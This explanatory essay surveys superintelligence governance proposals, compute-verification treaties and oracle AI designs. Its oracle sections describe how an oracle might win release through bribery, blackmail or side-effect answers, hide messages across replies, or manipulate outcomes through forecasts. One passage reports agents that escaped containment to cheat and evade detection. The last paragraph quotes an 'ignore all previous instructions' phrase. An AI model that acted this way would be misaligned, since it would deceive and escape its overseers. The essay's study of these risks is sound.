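OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, offered two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a project that many existing projects would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improved each year. The three also expected that the world would eventually need an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency to audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. This body could restrict how developers used their systems.

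The statement leaves most details of the joint project open, including who would own it and whether anyone could stay out. Altman and his colleagues wanted people around the world to decide democratically what limits AI should have, but admitted that they did not know how to arrange this. The yearly limit would not prevent rival systems, because all the developers would keep building their own. It might still make preventive war less likely by ruling out sudden jumps in power, but only if everyone could measure improvement and trust the measurements.

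*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), written by 29 researchers and policy specialists and published by an institute at Oxford, proposes creating another AI developer. (Adrien Abecassis is not the David Abecassis who wrote about the threat of sabotage.) The paper addresses "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and resources that cannot keep up with the United States and China on their own. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Other countries must therefore either depend on foreign systems, whose owners could cut them off, or use less AI and fall behind.

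Abecassis and colleagues want these countries to pool their chips, researchers and data in a partnership with a few main sites. Members would share costs and benefits, perhaps through licences based on what each had contributed. Appointed managers would run the work with some government oversight, and the founders would decide the rest of the design.

The partnership would struggle to match the American companies' spending. Abecassis and colleagues project that a single leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion by 2028, and most of the chips would have to come from American firms. They hope that better algorithms and an emphasis on trustworthy AI will make up some of the difference. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count overstates the available talent, because it includes people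 who left those countries long ago and may not want to return.

The blueprint's purpose is independence. If it succeeded, it would add another advanced developer. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, an extra competitor can make careless development more likely. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a responsible project could push other developers to improve by competing with them for scarce researchers. It would also give its members a stronger voice in negotiations over global rules.

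Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a model that relies on ordinary company law. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares widely, including to foreign governments and strategic rivals. The host government would promise not to nationalise them. He thinks investors would trust established property rights more than an untested treaty organisation, and that companies could adopt the model much sooner.

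Ownership would be wide, but some shareholders would have more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone could buy class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares would carry 10 votes and class C shares 1,000. The company might sell class B and C shares only to citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI. The host government could still ban a product or halt development. To protect foreign investors, the data centres could be programmed to run only while enough countries kept sending a coded signal, so that a group of them could shut the centres down if the host seized the company.

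Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project that all Americans owned equally would score 0.96. Both are extremely unequal on this measure, though open investment is less so.

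The model can work with one company or many, and Bostrom does not choose between them. A government that wanted only one could help its favourite buy the others or deny them chips. He accepts that a chance to buy shares would not persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects today, though it might make them less desperate to win. He likewise argues that a project modelled on Intelsat or on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would not stop competitors unless governments also agreed to ban them.

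### Letting the first AI stop the others

An AI could enforce the monopoly itself. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) note that making one AI safe does not stop someone elsewhere from building a dangerous one. They classify remedies by how many advanced AIs would exist. In the class they call "One AI", the first superintelligent system prevents any others from appearing. It might do this by force, or by becoming so successful in business or so skilled at negotiation that nobody resists. The class also includes a system that many countries build together and, as Wei Dai imagined, rival AIs that merge.

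Turchin and colleagues think the forceful version could cause a war. If Americans built the first such AI, it would have to stop projects in China, which might count as an attack under international law. So China might launch a preventive attack, perhaps with nuclear weapons. If a Chinese AI were also nearly complete, it might resist, and people could die in the resulting war or become hostages. Turchin and colleagues prefer less centralised approaches, such as a large collection of specialised AI services that could together watch for dangerous systems.

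In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a gentler guardian, a system more intelligent than humans by about as much as humans are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its job would be to suppress dangerous technology while people worked out how to safely reach the Singularity, by which he meant the point at which intelligence far beyond the human level transforms the world.

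The AI Nanny's built-in goals would include ending disease and scarcity. Its design would discourage it from changing those goals or rapidly making itself more intelligent, and would require it to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel chose for convenience. It would also avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. This is weaker than a veto, because the AI would judge what people would oppose. Goertzel's later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a version that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

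Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technology and that it will let smaller and smaller groups do enormous damage, faster than human institutions can respond. He thinks a limited AI guardian would be much easier to build than an AI that stays friendly while it repeatedly improves itself. Critics cited by Turchin and colleagues reply that building the guardian would require solving almost all the same safety problems. Turchin and colleagues agree when the guardian is as far above people as people are above apes, but they suggest that a weaker one might be manageable. The weakest they describe is a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own that enforces a ban on self-improving AI.

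Goertzel accepts that putting the AI Nanny in charge would require either unusually close cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party installing it without asking anyone else.

### What each design is for

The table compares the designs that answer most of the main questions.

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Bridge-power partnership | Open global investment | AI Nanny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
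| Who belongs | Any country | Nine founders; others can buy shares | Countries with AI strengths outside the US and China | Investors, including foreign governments | The whole world, perhaps without its consent |
| Can others build? | Not above about 10²⁴ operations | Above 10²⁷, only with approval | Yes | Yes, unless governments back a single company | Not if it threatens the AI's goals |
| Who decides day to day? | Left open | The US, through its majority; hired companies do the work | Appointed managers | Company managers | The AI |
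| Who has a veto? | Left open | The US on everything; any four founders on major decisions | Left to the founders | The host government, over products and development | Nobody directly |
| Who owns the system? | Left open | The project, whose shareholders are countries, companies and individuals | Left to the founders | Shareholders | Left open |
| Permitted uses | Science first, general AI later if safe | Broad use, with bans on dangerous applications | Business, public services and defence | Whatever regulators allow | Suppressing dangerous technology; ending disease and scarcity |
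| Sharing of benefits | Fair shares for members | Profits by investment, with 10% for countries that obey the rules | Licences and shared research | Dividends and taxes | Necessities for everyone |

Few of these designs are mainly meant to prevent a war between superintelligences. MAGIC is a response to the danger of losing control of AI, and it excludes competitors so that nobody has to hurry. Forethought wants a monopoly for a similar reason, and also to keep any one country from using superintelligence to rule the rest. Bostrom hopes that governments with shares in a foreign company would be less inclined to sabotage it, which could reduce conflict between states even if several AIs existed. Only the "One AI" class is defined by the absence of rival systems.

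MAGIC could also remove rival systems if both the United States and China joined and kept to the ban. Forethought's coalition is less likely to do so because it would begin without China. Forethought lists racing and conflict among the possible results. If China stayed out and continued to build, it would compete with a project backed by the combined resources of the United States and eight allies.

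## Keeping everyone else from building one

For a superintelligent system to remain the only one, someone must be able to stop everyone else from building another. That means finding the world's AI chips, tracking new ones, limiting the size of training runs, inspecting data centres, restricting research and responding when somebody cheats.

Two groups have worked through these steps in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.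 The group calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Neither scheme starts by building a single system. The MIRI draft bans everyone from building superintelligence, and a jointly monitored global project appears only as one possible condition for lifting the ban. Plan A lets many companies reach the frontier. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo called a monopoly on AI terrible. Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, with no global regulator.

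A global body that ran the only permitted project would still need almost all of these controls. Exempting one project from a ban on large training runs doesn't make a secret data centre any easier to find. Inspectors would also have to watch the permitted project, because its chips, staff and discoveries could help a secret rival.

### Finding the chips

Both schemes focus on chips because software can cross a border in seconds, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors. Planners usually count these processors in units of one Nvidia chip, the H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many.

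Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a facility open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, while a small firm might have to move its chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Countries would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

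Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s from its buildings and power use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For those, the authorities would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians.

New chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty could buy almost none, which would give them a reason to join.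 The United States and China would both have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment, because a country could keep using the equipment for years after leaving the treaty.

The same narrow supply chain gives several smaller countries a strong bargaining position. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as side issues, when each would bargain for technology, exemptions or security guarantees. The MIRI draft does discuss Taiwan. Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without having joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it could accept chip inspections on similar terms.

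Estimates of how many chips the search would miss come from models, and no government has yet attempted such a search. The best-known figure is from Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A. He says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, points out that the hidden share in the scenario itself is no more than about 1%. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate from one of the plan's technical supplements that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

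### Limiting and inspecting training

The MIRI draft limits training runs by the number of floating-point operations they use.

| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| New model | Below 10²² | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ | Banned |

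The ban would start at the same level as MAGIC's, which is below current practice. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded 10²⁴. Anyone can download many of these, so the draft does not recall them and only limits how much more people may train them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

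For a run in the middle band, a developer would have to hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its training data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. The size limit on undeclared clusters fits these thresholds because sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would take about a week to complete 10²² operations and two years to complete 10²⁴.

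Both schemes permit running existing models, so inspectors would also need to distinguish that from training new ones. With current methods, chips have to exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so chips connected by slow cables can run a model for users but cannot practically train a large one. Inspectors could measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Chips secure enough to monitor from a distance may need another two to five years of development.

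The equipment would not be especially expensive. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial cost of less than $10 billion, plus an extra 0.1% to 1% on the cost of each new data centre. Getting inspectors into sites is likely to be harder than paying for the equipment. The MIRI draft allows gentler inspections at military and intelligence sites because governments would otherwise refuse to sign, but those are the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

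A cheat might try to split a training run across many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could divide a 10-gigawatt run among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would still be a huge data centre that satellites could spot. Using ordinary devices is much less promising. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used AI chips rather than ordinary devices. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on phones and home computers would take 5% to 10% of all such devices in the world.

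### A ceiling that moves

The freeze in Plan A is temporary. In the scenario, both countries stop all new training runs in 2029 while they declare their chips and install monitoring devices. Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise at the same time and rate. Private companies still train the models, but in data centres that the other country can audit, and they publish almost all their research.

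Around 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field and the ceiling on its capabilities stops rising. The two countries then keep these systems in secure data centres and use them for alignment research. A cautious advance to superintelligence starts around 2040.

The moving ceiling partly explains why the plan allows for some hidden chips. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s for a secret Chinese project. Hamamoto reports that 2,800 H100s make up about 0.001% of the world's compute in the scenario, which implies a total of 280 million, so the secret project would have about 0.5%. The legal projects would have most of the rest and would keep improving while the secret one tried to catch up.

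Alexander reports the team's calculation that the hidden 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. A secret project would have to make fast progress and stay undetected for all that time. The scenario, in a passage quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog, puts the chance of success below 10%. The reader who quoted the passage still worried that China might sign the deal and cheat simply because the deal would slow America down, even if China's secret project never won.

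Hidden chips would be a much greater threat to a permanent freeze. At the speed MIRI assumes, 1.5 million H100s working together perfectly would complete the forbidden 10²⁴ operations in about 11 minutes. Scher and colleagues therefore stress that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total.

If an exclusive international project kept advancing, a secret rival with half a per cent of the world's compute would probably fall further behind. But MAGIC's researchers are supposed to stop if they can't prove that the next model is safe, and a secret rival could use that time to catch up. Plan A has the same weakness after 2035. Rodriguez and Cox note that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, but according to the calculation about hidden chips, it would be safe for only a decade or so.

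### Restricting research

Limits on chips are not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, which 16 undeclared H100s could perform in nine days. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

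Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

The MIRI draft would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. It would not restrict work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery. An international office would decide which restricted research could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

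Scher and colleagues think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials would interview them and track where they worked, and American and Chinese auditors would work inside the riskiest organisations. Training runs in the middle band could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research. The draft leaves each country to set penalties strong enough to deter people. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. They also suggest paying people to avoid forbidden work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s.

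Plan A relies on openness instead. If companies publish how they train their models, outsiders can raise the alarm about unsafe methods or hidden loyalties. The plan also tries to slow the search for better algorithms by directing effort into larger data centres, because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm once it has leaked.

A critic in a forum discussion of the scenario argued that open research would probably produce a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for disclosure. Another participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, since both governments would then learn the method and each could use it without the other knowing. A member of the AI Futures Project was open to stricter rules but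 thought that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

An exclusive project would have a version of this problem that neither scheme faces, because it would employ many of the world's best AI researchers, and each improvement they made would reduce the number of chips a rival needed. Rivals could copy the project's methods if it published them. If it kept them secret, as MAGIC would, outsiders could not check its work, and one leak could undo years of chip control.

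### Responding to a breach

The MIRI draft assumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This follows the Acheson-Lilienthal plan's treatment of uranium mines. Inspectors would need to prove only that a training run took place and how big it was.

Members would first respond to a rival project with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt it by other means, including sabotage. A treaty would remove one weakness of the sabotage threat by defining in advance what would trigger a response. Gathering the chips into known sites would also make them easier to disable.

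Punishing the United States or China would be harder, because they would be the only initial members of the council in charge, which could act only if both agreed. Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto over punishment, but the MIRI draft gives one to each of the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect the two to watch each other with their own intelligence agencies and to jointly pressure everyone else.

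Either country could also break out openly. The draft leaves existing chips in use, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start training quickly. If the world dismantled its chips and chip factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more and give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues decided that this was not clearly worth losing all the useful work AI chips do.

Plan A is designed so that both sides lose their new data centres if the deal collapses. Hamamoto describes this arrangement, which the scenario calls mutually assured compute destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada, close to American forces, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, close to Chinese forces. If the United States tried to seize the Chinese sites, China would destroy them, and the United States would do the same to its own sites if China tried to seize them. A later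 summary for policymakers proposes only self-destruct switches.

Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests and that vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability. Fearon's theory supports the second point, because a side that thought it could destroy the other's data centres and save its own would have a reason to strike first.

### How enforcement wears away

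Better algorithms and better chips would undermine a monopoly even if nobody broke the rules. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work, which makes it easier to hide. Astral Codex Ten warns that once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, no deal between governments that distrust each other will hold, because a few hidden machines would be enough to break it.

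Plan A adds a danger by allowing so many new data centres. Hamamoto reports that in the scenario the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s by 2034, over 200 times the total implied for 2029. *Additional research for Plan A* mentions a criticism by Tom Davidson, who calls this extra compute "dry tinder". If the agreement failed, governments could immediately use all of it for AI research, and the new race would be much faster than the one they had stopped. Kokotajlo therefore wants the new data centres destroyed if the agreement fails.

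*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that a failed pause may use up both the political support for another one and any lead the more careful developers had. The author still thinks a simple slowdown would probably be better than none.

One variant of the plan would restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve slowly. A participant in the forum discussion guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would leave less compute for a secret project to use, but the legal projects would also have a smaller advantage over one.

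All these estimates suggest that outside enforcement could protect a monopoly for perhaps a decade or two. A global project would have to use that time to build a superintelligence it could trust, and might then rely on that system to prevent rivals, as in the "One AI" proposals. If the system was not ready in time, the project would have to accept competitors or support much more intrusive surveillance.

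### Leaving the agreement

Members can also end a monopoly by withdrawing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for deciding that it had achieved its purpose and could end. Most instead have rules for how a dissatisfied member may leave.

Members have used these withdrawal clauses. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, let any member end the agreement for everyone by giving notice, and Japan eventually did so.

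Finke assumes a treaty between China and the NATO countries that limits the computation used in training, and compares several ways of deciding when to relax the limit. A fixed end date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safe. Companies could also prepare to race as soon as it passed. A panel of experts might judge safety better, but governments may not let it overrule them. A long period without accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because accidents with today's models reveal little about much stronger ones, and someone who wanted the limit to stay could cause an accident on purpose.

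Finke recommends that the treaty initially last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest a leading data centre has been built is roughly four months, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty started to catch up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

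Four months' notice of withdrawal would be short for a treaty protecting a monopoly. The other countries would have only that long to persuade the departing country to stay or to prepare for a race, because it would then be free to build a rival system. But countries that had given their chips and researchers to a global project might have little to restart with. A country hosting the project's data centres would be an exception, since it might try to seize them. The consultants of 1946 wanted atomic plants spread among countries because of much the same risk.

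Finke also considers MIRI's suggested condition, that the restrictions loosen once a global AI project exists. The project would reduce the pressure to race, but a successful one could become powerful compared with any single member state. Governments may not want to create such a body, in which case the condition might never be met. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the restrictions in force by refusing.

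Moving from a ban to a single shared system would be difficult. Governments might agree to the ban because it limits their rivals, then balk at creating something stronger than themselves. They would be less exposed if the project controlled neither the inspectors nor the power to switch off its chips.

### Governments and companies in late 2026

No government has adopted either scheme. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. Four initiatives from the autumn of 2026 show how much governments and companies were willing to consider.

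The global framework that António Guterres requested on 23 November would have the widest reach. So far it is only a request, and the oversight he wants would not prevent any country or company from building its own superintelligence.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the Call does not bind either of the governments that both schemes depend on.

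The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is a set of voluntary American commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The auditors may make each company more careful, but the companies can still build competing systems, and the Accord does not apply to China.

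Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made the proposal closest to Plan A's moving ceiling. On 30 November they suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested measure was perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Even with a better measure, several companies would reach each limit with their own systems, so the proposal would slow a race between rival systems but not reduce them to one.

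Hamamoto reports that Plan A puts the chance of anything like its plan happening at 3% to 15%, and the chance of a race at nearly full speed at 25% to 50%.

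## Making the single system an oracle

If governments built the world's only superintelligence, they would have no equally capable system to stop it if its goals turned out to be wrong. One precaution is to make it an oracle, which would only answer questions. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is designing an AI of this kind, treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to act, each of which a system can have in varying degrees. An oracle would have as much intelligence as possible and as little as possible of the other two.

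With this precaution, a global body would still need people to enforce its monopoly. An oracle could tell inspectors where a secret data centre probably was, but unlike the guardians in the "One AI" proposals, it could not shut the data centre down.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom compared oracles with two other kinds of system in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad, open-ended goals without waiting for commands. An oracle asked about malaria would explain how to eradicate it. A genie told to eradicate malaria would eradicate it and stop. A sovereign responsible for human health might start on malaria without being told to, then move on to other diseases.

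An oracle may or may not have goals of its own. A pocket calculator has none, and the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* points out that it is already a superhuman oracle for arithmetic. But an oracle could also be an agent that can pursue its goals only through its choice of answers. Bostrom suspected that even software designed as a simple tool might come to resemble such an agent, because a search powerful enough to find original plans may work much like the pursuit of a goal. One participant in a later discussion, *Superintelligence 16*, was less worried, because today's general problem-solving programs search through possibilities without any agent emerging.

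Bostrom's chapter gives several reasons to prefer an oracle to a genie. An oracle's operators can isolate it more thoroughly, because it needs only a channel for questions and answers. It also needs less understanding of what people intend. A genie that misunderstood a command might do great harm before anyone noticed, whereas people could read an oracle's mistaken answer and ignore it. People could also get some use from an oracle they did not trust by asking for answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as mathematical proofs.

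An oracle would still give its operator great power, perhaps a decisive strategic advantage, and would do little to protect the operator from the results of a foolish question. The risks would therefore depend largely on who could question the oracle and who could see its answers.

### The case in "Thinking inside the box"

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They started from the premise that giving a superintelligence safe goals for everything it might do had proved harder than expected. Answering questions is a narrower job, so it might be easier to make safe. Operators could also compare the answers of several oracles, or restart the system after each answer to make it harder for it to carry out a plan over many conversations.

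The people who read the answers are a weak point in any such scheme. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists ways an oracle might get itself released, including bribery, blackmail, false benevolence and answers whose side effects eventually lead to its freedom. In informal experiments where one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, the supervisor agreed to let the oracle out surprisingly often. A few role-playing games are weak evidence about real operators, but a superintelligent oracle would probably be more persuasive than the people who played it.

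Comparing the answers of several oracles would help only if the oracles did not share the same faults or goals. A global body could build several with different designs, but it would then be running more than one superintelligence. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

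An oracle's answers affect the world because people act on them. Suppose a government asks an oracle how likely a run on a large bank is. If the oracle forecasts that a run is unlikely, customers stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.05. If it forecasts that a run is likely, they hurry to withdraw their money and the chance is 0.95. Either 0.05 or 0.95 would therefore be an accurate forecast.

Designers might reward the oracle for accuracy by penalising the square of its error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. If the oracle says p, and the chance of a run after people hear this is P, the expected penalty is

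P × (1 − P) + (P − p)².

The second term is 0 for both forecasts, because each matches the chance it produces. The first term is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the reassuring forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the alarming one. The totals are equal, so the oracle has no incentive to choose the forecast that saves the bank.

A small change gives the harmful forecast the better score. If an alarming forecast of 0.99 would make a run 99% likely, the expected penalty falls to 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The oracle now scores best by causing the panic, even if it has no goal of hurting anyone, because the outcome is more certain with the panic than without it. Designers could add a penalty for bank runs, but that would give the oracle a goal for how events turn out, which they had hoped to avoid.

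Rewarding accuracy also discourages useful warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks usually want self-negating prophecies. If an oracle warns that a dam will fail and engineers repair it in time, the warning was useful even though the forecast was wrong.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first remedy is the counterfactual oracle. Each time it answers, there is a small chance, say one in a hundred, that a machine will hide the answer from everyone, later compare it with what happened, and reward the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people read its answer. It can't tell in advance which will happen.

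A counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. To make the test hard, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is as intelligent as possible, that at least one answer would lead to its release, and that an ordinary oracle would value release above everything else. Even then, the counterfactual oracle does best by answering honestly, provided it can't tamper with the machine that scores it.

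In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 0.10 if nobody hears a forecast. A forecast of 0.10 has an expected penalty of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. A forecast of 0.95 adds (0.10 − 0.95)² = 0.7225, for a total of 0.8125. The oracle will therefore report 0.10. This scoring removes its incentive to start a panic, but an honest forecast could still do harm. If the chance of a run without a forecast were 0.60, the oracle would report 0.60, and publishing that figure might cause the bank to fail.

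The answers also describe what would happen if nobody heard them. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this effect by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When the forecast stayed hidden, each company made a fixed profit. When investors saw it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 and received a forecast of 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's errors fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For this company, a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but the network's training did not reward it for giving that forecast.

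This gap could be large for an oracle that served the whole world. If farmers everywhere relied on its harvest forecasts, those forecasts would still describe what would have happened in a year without a forecast.

The design also restricts which questions people can ask. They have to specify each one precisely enough for a machine to score the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors will test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. If the machine hides an urgent answer, officials can't get around this by asking a second oracle, because the first would predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests hiding the answers only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning. People could then read every real answer, though each would still describe a world in which nobody had read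 it.

### Choosing from a short list

The second remedy, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that people believe to be safe, which in the extreme case are just yes and no. It might still have an incentive to escape, but it could not phrase a bribe or an argument. Its reward must also depend on one answer at a time, or it could spread a dangerous message over many harmless-looking replies.

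This does not help in the bank example. If the government asks whether there will be a run, either answer, "yes" or "no", will prove right 95% of the time. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent. They say the worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

An oracle that can only choose from a short list can still help with some difficult judgements. Suppose a research agency is deciding which of several projects to fund. It can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The agency doesn't have to define success in advance if judges can recognise it in the results.

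An oracle limited to very short messages can't explain anything. If people thought any five-bit message was safe, the oracle could choose among 32 answers, which is enough to pick the most promising of 32 drugs that chemists have already designed, but not to describe a new one. Asking two oracles for five bits each would distinguish 1,024 answers, but the two halves could combine into a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people could check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

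Both remedies also assume that the oracle tries to maximise the reward its designers chose, which a misaligned oracle might not do.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, the leading current attempt to build an oracle, is meant to have no goals. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as an alternative to AI agents. Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 to build it. The case for an alternative has since become more pressing. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

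The core of the design is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 as an example, and the Predictor returns 0.05. Today's chatbots first learn to continue human writing, and Bengio thinks they acquire human drives such as self-preservation from it. Further training then rewards them for answers that people like.

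In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to remove both influences. First, a program sorts the training data. It records measurements, the results of computer programs and mathematical proofs as facts, and almost everything else as something a particular source said. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the Predictor learns that the website made the claim and has to work out separately whether it is true. Likewise, an instruction to ignore all previous instructions becomes a record that somebody wrote those words, which the Predictor has no reason to obey.

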